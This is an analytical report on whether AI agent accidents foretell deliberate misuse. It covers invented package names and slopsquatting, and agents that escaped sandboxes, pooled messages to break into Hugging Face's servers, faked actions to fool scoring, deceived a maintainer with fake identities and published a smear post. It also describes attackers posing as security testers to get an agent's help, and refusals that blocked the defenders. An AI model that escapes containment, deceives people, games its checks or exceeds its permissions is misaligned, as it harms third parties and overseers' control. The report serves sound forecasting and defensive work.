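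For attacker-operated agents, eleven months is the most defensible figure for the gap between accident and attack, because JADEPUFFER is the only one of the two attacks that did real damage. But this is a single interval, and there is little sign that the two events were connected. The Replit accident could not have justified the timing of a prediction, made in August 2025, that an extortionist would use an agent to destroy a database within a year. That prediction would have been correct, but the Replit agent had not needed to break into anything, so its accident gave no basis for estimating when an attacker's agent would be able to.

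## Software dependencies, by accident and by attack

Mistakes about outside software are more promising evidence than accidental deletions, because the mistake itself can give an attacker a way in. If an agent asks for a package that does not exist, anyone who publishes a package under that name may get it onto the user's machine.

### How one package reaches many programs

Few programmers write everything their programs need. Someone building a budgeting tool will probably use one published package to read spreadsheets and another to draw charts. Each is a dependency, meaning outside software that the program needs to run. The programmer lists the dependencies in a file called a manifest, often with a version number for each, and a tool called a package manager downloads them from a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. Packages have dependencies of their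 own, so one choice can bring in a long chain of code that nobody on the project picked (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*).

A harmful change to a popular package can reach everyone who installs or updates it until somebody notices. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how North Korean hackers poisoned trusted packages in software that millions of developers use every week. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

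Agents make three kinds of mistake with dependencies:

- changing a package's version although nobody asked for that
- installing a version with a publicly known security flaw
- naming a package that does not exist, which researchers call a package hallucination

When an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, security researchers call it slopsquatting.

### Unrequested changes and unsafe versions

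Researchers have measured how often agents change dependencies, but not how often they do so against the user's wishes. Singla and colleagues studied 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests (proposed code changes) on popular GitHub projects, including 53,277 made by agents. About a quarter of the agents' changes were version updates, compared with 16% of people's, but the data don't show which updates anyone had requested. Twist and Zhang (2025) found in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, so agents may have no chance to make this kind of mistake in most of their work.

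The best evidence on current agents comes from Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*. They gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three times each, without mentioning any dependency. In the runs where the agent used the expected package, Opus chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

Those averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Both agents chose outdated versions in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers, because they relied on memory. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. With PyPI and npm, where the agents mostly used tools that fetch the latest release, neither agent chose an outdated version. Some of the outdated choices were deliberate, to keep packages compatible.

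An outdated version isn't necessarily dangerous. Singla and colleagues checked whether the versions in their pull requests had security flaws that were already public at the time:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Share of those with a safe version available | 87% | 83% |
| Flaws fixed by other changes | 826 | 1,975 |

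In a study published in January 2026, agents introduced more flaws than they fixed, while people fixed three times as many as they introduced. But a larger share of the flaws people introduced were critical, 23% compared with 12% for agents. The agents may also have had different tasks from the people, and they are now at least a year old.

These mistakes add little to a forecast of misuse. People choose vulnerable versions about two thirds as often as agents do, and criminals were exploiting known flaws long before coding agents existed. If agents chose vulnerable versions more often, attackers would have more targets, but that wouldn't show that attacks had become easier to carry out.

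### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues ran the standard study of invented package names, testing 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open-source models invented 21.7%. Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked the names against the live registries, counting a name as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

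| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate in one column and the best in the other. It gave no usable code for 32% of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Anyone tracking these rates would need to use the same denominator each time.

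The best of the newer models invents packages at about the same rate as the best model from 2024, which invented 3.6% of its packages. The leading models seem to have barely improved on this problem in two years, although in simulations of other accidents, newer models had stopped repeating some of the older models' mistakes. The large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared, at least for DeepSeek.

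These rates are for models answering questions. Churilov did not test agents, which may catch their own mistakes if they can search a registry. Sharma and colleagues did test agents, but they built their tasks around the most-downloaded packages, where invented names are least likely, and counted only outdated versions. Forecasters therefore have a careful measurement of how often models invent package names, but not of how often agents try to install them.

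Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. They counted some correct code as wrong because a Python package's name in the registry can differ from the name used in a program. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the data, but they account for 42% of the mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once. But a defender could prevent a large share of the danger by reserving about a hundred names.

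### The package published during Anthropic's test

In one of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had instructions to break into a fictional company as an exercise. It found a document telling the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name. Because a misconfiguration had left the agent with internet access, the package went to the real PyPI. It ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later.

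Anthropic later concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. The damage was smaller than the number of systems suggests, because only that company was broken into and no ordinary programmer seems to have installed the package. The incident still counts as realized harm under the rule that Kumar and colleagues use, because a test can have real consequences for a third party.

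Whoever wrote the exercise had put the name in the document, so no model had invented it, but the agent saw that it could be useful. The accident is therefore evidence that an agent can exploit an unclaimed name, which is relevant to attacker-operated agents, but it is not evidence of how often ordinary agents create such opportunities. The agent was also inefficient. It took about 1,400 actions to publish the package, mostly because it had trouble opening an account, which a person could have done in minutes.

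Anthropic then ran other models through a simulation of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If that improvement carries over to real systems, such accidents will become rarer, but there is no sign that the newer models would be less able to publish a malicious package for a criminal. The misuse filters on a released product might still stop a criminal, and Anthropic found that those on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the attack.

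### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another case from July 2026, in which an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an existing public open-source project while attempting one of the institute's hacking exercises. The agent had to persuade one of the project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds details from AISI's technical report and Reuters. The project was a small program called myNetwork, and the agent wrongly believed that infecting the program would give it control of a target in the exercise. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied this, altered the code and claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. It also posed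 as a second person, this time an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the change (Carrier Management, 2026). Demir began to doubt his conclusion, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI has found no evidence of harm from this or the other unsanctioned actions in its test runs. Yet OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) classes the case as having caused harm, because of the attempt itself and the fake identities. A forecaster should record it as a near miss. It is unclear how the agent understood its situation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

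The agent kept up a deception in public, even when challenged, without instructions to deceive anyone. That is the important fact for forecasting misuse, because a criminal could send similar proposals to thousands of projects and would need only one careless maintainer to accept. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. But a forecaster would need to know how many maintainers would have accepted the change, and a single refusal can't show that.

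### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown several times that attackers could exploit unclaimed package names. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered react-codeshift, a name that coding agents kept writing into programs although no such package existed. *幽靈依賴* ("Ghost Dependencies") (張, 2026) reports that 237 GitHub projects downloaded the package within weeks. By registering the name, Eriksen also kept criminals from using it.

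*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a July demonstration in which invented names led popular AI assistants to run researchers' code. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that nine platforms were susceptible. In August, other researchers registered an unclaimed package name that companies' own documentation for AI agents pointed to. *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted the researchers' server within an hour. Testing models for invented names could not have caught this mistake, because it was in the documentation.

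There is much less evidence of criminals doing the same. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. The engineer checked it by hand, saw that the project was only days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. A forecaster would want to record a near miss like this, but the account is secondhand, and the "one in five" in the title is the average for 2024 models.

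Churilov provides firmer evidence. By November 2026, about six months after his test, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. At least one package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or to people with no interest in AI. So far, there appears to be no well-documented case of a criminal stealing anything through a name that a model invented.

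In PromptMink, the main campaign known to target coding agents, a North Korea-linked group has been publishing working packages since September 2025, according to 張. The group designed the packages so that language models would recommend them, and hid malware among their dependencies. A check for invented names would not flag these packages, because they exist. Other North Korean hackers approached programmers with fake job offers and coding tests. Their attack did not depend on an agent making a mistake, and one of their malicious packages had more than 10,000 downloads before anyone identified it.

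### Why invented names look like a good warning

In Bouke's formula, a hijacker normally has to raise *a*, the chance that the agent attempts the harmful act, and someone who operates an agent has to raise *b*, the chance that the attempt succeeds. With invented package names, *a* stays the same because the agent makes the same mistake for the same innocent user whether or not an attacker is waiting. The installation fails until someone registers the name, so *b* is zero, and the attacker only has to register the name to raise it.

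Suppose coding agents try to install a package that doesn't exist 1,000 times a month. In March nobody has registered the name, so the installations fail and do no harm. In April an attacker registers it, and up to 1,000 machines install the attacker's code. The failed installations in March would have given a good estimate of the damage in April, and a more direct one than any count of deleted databases gives.

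This attack also avoids two of the gaps in the forecasting idea, because the model doesn't have to obey a malicious request and the attacker gets whatever permissions the agent's user has. The attacker still can't choose who will install the package, but that matters less to a thief who will take anyone's passwords. Before anyone is harmed, defenders can ask models thousands of questions, list the package names they invent and have the registries reserve those names.

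### How the warning has performed

The record suggests that researchers can find these openings before attackers use them. Churilov's models produced the package name that was later used for malware, at a time when nobody is known to have put malware there. A registry that had reserved all 2,282 names in April would have prevented this, with little downside, since hardly anyone else wanted them.

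The evidence is less encouraging on whether defenders can predict which names attackers will use. The name with known malware was not among the 104 that all five models invent, which are the obvious ones to watch. One of those 104 was registered (1.0%), compared with 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%), but with so few registrations, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. PyPI's rules may also have kept the number of registrations down. Its security team told Churilov that outsiders could register only 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names on an earlier list.

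The rates also don't help much in predicting when attackers will start to use invented names, because the best models invented about as many in 2026 as in 2024. Spracklen and colleagues had released their data by January 2025, and the malware in Churilov's data appeared after April 2026, which suggests a lead time of at least 15 months. But at least 23 of the packages that the models suggested had already contained malware, which the registries had removed. Counting those cases would make the lead time negative, although attackers may have chosen some of the names to catch people's typing errors, a trick more than a decade old, and models may have learned others from traces of the packages themselves.

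Churilov also unintentionally tested whether publishing an accident prompts attackers to exploit it. His list of names that all five models invent became public by mistake on 30 April and stayed public for six months. Those names were registered no more often than similar unpublished ones, and the data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. This is some reassurance for anyone who wants to publish accident data, but perhaps few attackers saw the list. Churilov knows of only 20 downloads from one archive and one public copy.

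### Blocking names before an agent uses them

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a system that checks the registry for each package an agent tries to declare. If the package is outdated or doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and shows the agent what to fix. With YUL running, the agents ended up on the latest release in 39 of the 42 Opus runs and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs that had begun with an outdated version. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how well YUL stops invented package names.

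Checking whether a package exists blocks an invented name while it is harmless but lets it through once an attacker has registered it. The check is still useful because a name that an agent writes into a manifest today may stay there until someone registers it. In Churilov's data, the unpublished names that attracted a registration typically did so after about three months. But many of the wrong names already exist. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of invented packages, and all four existed. One was a table formatter last updated in 2012, which would not help someone extract tables from PDF files.

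A better check would also consider a package's age and popularity, as the engineer at Softjourn did. This can conflict with YUL's rule of always using the newest release. Some update tools wait a few days before adopting a new version, which gives others time to discover malware. A one-day wait would have avoided the package from Anthropic's test.

Attackers also don't have to rely on accidents. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) showed that they can steer a coding agent into naming packages that don't exist. Nobody could list those names in advance by asking models ordinary questions. Defenders can learn from accident rates which names to reserve, but not the maximum number an attacker could create.

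Registries may be the best place to count these mistakes. PyPI or npm receives a request whenever an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, whichever model the agent runs on. Registry logs could therefore cover open-weight models, which no developer can monitor. The logs would also include people's typing errors, and a registry can't always tell a person from an agent. But a sudden rise in requests for one nonexistent package would be worth acting on in either case, and the registry could reserve the name the same day.

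## Runaway actions and break-ins, by accident and by attack

Researchers found the danger of invented package names before criminals are known to have profited from it, but spies and extortionists were using agents to break into other people's systems months before any agent is known to have done so by accident. The accidents may still have warned of larger attacks, or of attacks that need less human help. The best evidence on this is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which grew out of agents' habit, also seen in ordinary work, of continuing when they should stop.

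### Agents that kept going

Around the end of 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had used their hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for it. A firewall alert led them to discover it. Criminals have secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers for more than a decade, so this accident was not an early warning. But it does show how a hijacker could profit from an agent with access to expensive hardware, which they usually couldn't do by having it delete a database.

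The Institute for Security and Technology describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish them on GitHub instead. OpenAI has noted that earlier models gave up at the same kind of obstacle. Accidents like this may therefore become possible because models persist for longer, even if they are not much more skilled.

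The best-known case of an agent going too far in ordinary work involves matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent proposed a change to its code, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors. The Loss of Control Observatory gave this case its highest score. Zenity Labs suspects that the agent was acting out a bold personality its operator had given it. The operator, who is anonymous, later denied asking for the post but released standing instructions that told the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

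This accident is better evidence about misuse than most of the deletions. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database had access that a stranger would lack, but anyone can start a blog and read a volunteer's public history. A malicious operator might not even have to ask for a smear. They could give an agent a combative personality, send it into an argument and deny responsibility for the result. People could already write such posts themselves, so the agent only makes harassment easier, and one post doesn't show how much easier.

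### Nine weeks of warning signs

On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to complete a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent tried to reach the internet through an internal service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

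None of these early tasks involved hacking. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know its significance. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI repaired it, which also erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

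Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. These signs predicted the accident very well. The attack on Hugging Face began about nine weeks after the spreadsheet task and involved the same persistence, search for a way out and habit of leaving notes. But the evidence was in OpenAI's logs, where outside forecasters could not see it.

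### What the agents did at Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used in that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

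OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, one that had decided its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to the same board. METR counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Some agents coordinated the others, gave out assignments and recruited volunteers for experiments that risked ruining the volunteer's own task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

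The agents left their test environment, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and concluded "We won't" in reasoning that OpenAI quotes.

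Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The damage might have been greater if the agents that stopped on 12 July had kept running, so the actual damage is an uncertain guide to what they could have done.

### A motive that changed in the retelling

On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had been looking for test solutions, and a week later Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation for the attack. METR's investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. The agents had worked out the correct flags within hours, but they did not submit them, because they believed the scoring program would also check how the flags had been obtained.

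The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version did not check their method, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

A database entry written in July would have listed stealing answers as the motive. Correcting that motive matters less for predicting misuse than for predicting accidents, because a criminal has their own motive. METR also found that agents had faked actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts to fool the scoring program. These were small, obvious tests, and METR found no large-scale deception. But if agents learned to falsify developers' logs well, accident counts based on those logs would be unreliable.

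### The harm, and California's lawsuit

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it reported unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI later established that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials.

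For about a week, Hugging Face mistook the accident for an attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and wondered whether the attacker was using an open-weight model or had jailbroken a commercial one. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. A forecaster who stopped collecting data on 19 July would have recorded the break-in as a successful, deliberate attack using an AI agent.

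Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The investigators used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. OpenAI's agents, meanwhile, had been running with reduced safeguards. Tests of what a model can do for an attacker don't measure how much safeguards slow down defenders.

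On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) summarises the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company works. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

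The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. These may not be the same thing, since an agent can ignore its instructions without leaving its sandbox. Bot Mutiny points out that the Guardian's report of the 80 incidents doesn't explain what they were. Without knowing what happened in them and how many tests were run, forecasters can't use the figure to estimate a rate.

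### How far it resembles a capability test

The break-in is closer to a capability test than to an everyday failure such as a deleted database, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task with its misuse filters off. It shows what these models could do when told to hack, which is roughly what a criminal would want to know.

The accident was more informative than a test in one way, because Hugging Face had real defenders and the agents had no copy of its private code to study beforehand. It was worse than a test in other ways. Nobody can repeat it, because OpenAI locked away the main model, which even METR's investigators could not run. Nobody chose how difficult the target would be, either. If the agents had picked a company with weaker security, the same skills would have produced a more alarming accident.

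OpenAI later tested how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about accidents, but a criminal running an agent on their own software would leave those instructions out, and the agent would be just as skilled at breaking in.

Part of the event was still an everyday failure. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to talk to one another, and the message boards began with spreadsheets and missing files. The same tendency appeared in Wang and colleagues' offline replication, which involved no hacking. A record of the accident should separate the unrequested cooperation, which is evidence about how agents behave, from the break-in, which is evidence about what they can do.

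### Attackers who were already using agents

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In mid-September the company detected the suspected Chinese espionage campaign mentioned earlier, by a group it calls GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a small number of them.

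The spies got Claude to help by posing as employees of a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The agent sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm its account.

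Reports of attacks with less supervision came a year later. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that the researchers named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system turned newly published security fixes into working attacks and launched them automatically. Its code contained comments in Russian, and it had stolen data from French media, entertainment and education websites. The attacks were fast but left obvious traces.

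Eight days later, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a study of several more campaigns. It describes attackers who used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across different platforms. The attackers relied on standard tools, which suggests that the agents saved labour rather than invented new methods.

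The same week, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded without causing major disruption. The true success rate may be lower than four in five, because victims reported the attacks voluntarily and an organisation whose defences stopped an agent may never have known it had anything to report.

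Nobody has publicly identified the attackers in the Swiss cases. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency describes the cases as attacks, and that is by far the most likely explanation, but Hugging Face was equally sure in July that it had been attacked.

### Four claims to be first

Anthropic called GTG-1002's campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Sysdig called JADEPUFFER the first documented agentic ransomware. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the Hugging Face incident the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) is more cautious and calls it "one of the first". In November, Google reported what it called the first attack to run from beginning to end with no human involved.

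These claims are compatible, because "autonomous" means something different in each. The next table separates three decisions that a person could make.

| | Who chose the victim | Who carried out the attack | Who approved the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Mostly the agent | People, at a few points |
| JADEPUFFER | A person | The agent | Apparently nobody |
| Hugging Face | The agents | The agents | Only other agents |
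| exploit_agent | Unclear | The system | Nobody |

The Hugging Face incident is the only one in which agents clearly chose a victim that no person had in mind. If autonomy means acting without any human direction, the Cloud Security Alliance has a good case, although Anthropic's accidental break-ins began earlier and came to light later. Google's example is a better fit if autonomy means that an attacker can start a program and leave it running unattended, though JADEPUFFER may be an earlier one.

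The second meaning is more useful for forecasting misuse. Spies and extortionists usually have a victim or a type of victim in mind, so an agent that attacked someone else would be a nuisance to them. Autonomy lets them run intrusions without supervising each one, so the number they can attempt no longer depends on how many skilled people they employ.

### The lead time is negative

The following table counts from 11 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

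| Deliberate version | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations with Claude Code | Disclosed in August 2025 | −10 months or more |
| GTG-1002 | Detected in September 2025 | About −10 months |
| JADEPUFFER | Late June 2026 | About −2 weeks |
| exploit_agent | Reported in November 2026 | 4 months at most |
| First confirmed Swiss cases | Reported in November 2026 | 4½ months at most |

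The accident did not warn of the first deliberate intrusion by an agent, and choosing an earlier accident doesn't help much. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July dates from April 2026, about seven months after the company caught GTG-1002. A fourth, which Anthropic found later, dates from January 2026, which is also after it caught GTG-1002. An undiscovered accident could be older, but nobody could have used it as a warning.

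Break-ins followed this order because an agent needs the same skill to break in by accident as on purpose, and attackers were trying to use that skill as soon as it appeared. Developers were testing it too, but in environments meant to keep the agents away from real victims, so an accident required a failure of containment as well as a capable model. An attack required only the model and someone willing to misuse it. With deletions, by contrast, well-meaning users gave agents the dangerous access themselves, millions of times.

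The positive lead times in the table are also shorter than they look, because Google's date is the date of a report and the attacks must have started earlier. If exploit_agent was already running in early July, its lead time would be negative too.

### Did the accident warn of larger attacks?

In August OpenAI predicted that as comparable capabilities spread, others might use them deliberately, and that defenders would face attackers faster, better coordinated and working on a larger scale than people. Events that autumn fit most of this prediction. According to The Hacker News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. Italy's national response team watched agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.

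Google's figures are consistent with this. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws under attack in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. But a single month is weak evidence of a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used agents.

But the Hugging Face accident was a poor guide to the form the autumn attacks would take. In the accident, hundreds of agents concentrated on one victim and used previously unknown flaws. The Italian campaigns hit many victims quickly, and the British agency says the weaknesses involved are old ones, such as missing or default passwords and credentials left in public code. For such attacks, the supply of ready-made tools probably matters more than the skill of the best models, and the Swiss agency says the number of AI attack tools freely available online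 has nearly doubled since October.

The accident did provide new evidence about cooperation. An invented example shows why that could matter. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and one agent has a 1% chance of managing each. Working alone, it completes all three once in a million tries:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

If 700 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 0.07%. Now suppose they share what they find, so that once any agent has managed a step, all the others can start from there. The chance that at least one of the 700 manages a given step is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and the chance of completing all three is:

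0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

Sharing makes a remote possibility nearly certain, although no agent has become more skilled. The real advantage would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, and METR saw agents duplicate work and get in each other's way. But the pattern at Hugging Face was similar. One agent found a way to read data from the servers, another reproduced it and told the rest, and a third took control of a server later that day. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, so testing each agent alone would not have shown what the group could do.

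An attacker would need a lot of computing power to copy this method. METR's three investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services in six days just to analyse the agents' transcripts, and running tens of thousands of agents for days would presumably cost far more. At present, that probably limits the method to governments, well-funded criminals and anyone who can steal access to other people's computers.

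*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of METR's investigators, describes the event as a major warning shot and perhaps the last. That warning is chiefly about AI systems escaping human control. The accident gave little notice that attacks would soon run unattended. Anyone could have predicted that eight months earlier, in November 2025, after reading that GTG-1002's operators stepped in only a few times per intrusion. The accident did give new warning that attackers might set hundreds of agents to pool their discoveries against one victim. No attacker appears to have done so by early December 2026, so the lead time on that point is nearly five months and still growing.

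## Predicting when deliberate misuse becomes easy

A forecast that somebody will one day deliberately copy the pooled attack on Hugging Face is of little use, because it gives defenders no deadline and no later event can prove it wrong. A useful forecast has to define "easy" and name a date. The forecaster also has to show that the accident made the forecast better than one based on capability tests alone.

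### What counts as easy

A spy agency with a large budget can manage things that most criminals can't, so one success doesn't show that a kind of misuse is easy. Six measurements cover most of the difference between misuse that is possible and misuse that is easy. The thresholds below are examples, but a forecaster should choose thresholds before seeing any results.

| Measurement | Example of a threshold for "easy" |
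|---|---|
| Operator's skill | Some technical background, but no experience in security |
| Operator's time | One working day for each success |
| Money | $1,000 for each success |
| Success rate | One attempt in 20 against targets with ordinary defences |
| Access needed at the start | An internet connection, with no stolen password |
| Model safeguards | None, or ones the operator can get past within the day |

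Several of these combine into a single figure:

cost per success = (c + t × w) ÷ p

An attack can become easy even if the agent's success rate doesn't improve. The average cost of a success is (c + tw) ÷ p, where c is the cost of computing for one attempt, t is the number of hours the operator spends on it, w is the value of an hour of the operator's time, and p is the chance of success. Suppose an attempt uses $50 of computing and two hours of supervision at $50 an hour, and works one time in 20. Each success then costs (50 + 2 × 50) ÷ 0.05 = $3,000 and takes 40 hours of supervision. If the agent can run unattended with the same success rate, the cost falls to $1,000 and the operator spends almost no time on it.

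Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI (2026) measured the cost of one kind of attack in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Anyone who visited a booby-trapped page could have lost files and saved passwords, according to their summary, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026).

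That result meets the threshold for money, but it doesn't show that the whole crime is easy. The people running the model were AI researchers, not novices. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

Some harms were easy to cause before agents existed. Anyone with the password could delete a database, and anyone with an email address could publish a package. A forecast for these harms should estimate how much easier agents make them.

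### What an accident can establish

Goldstein and Sastry designed the PPOu framework for judging how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. An assessor asks whether the system can serve that purpose at all (plausibility), then how well it does so (performance), and then whether people use it that way in practice (observed use).

An accident is mainly evidence of plausibility, the stage at which a system only has to do the act, or something close to it, once. Assessors usually get this evidence from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm. Replit's agent provided similar evidence when it deleted a live database, though nobody was trying to make it do harm. Accidents are especially useful because of what Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. If testers fail to get a model to do something, they can't be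 sure whether it is unable to do it or whether they asked in the wrong way. An accident shows that the model can do it, though testers can't conclude from a lack of accidents that it can't.

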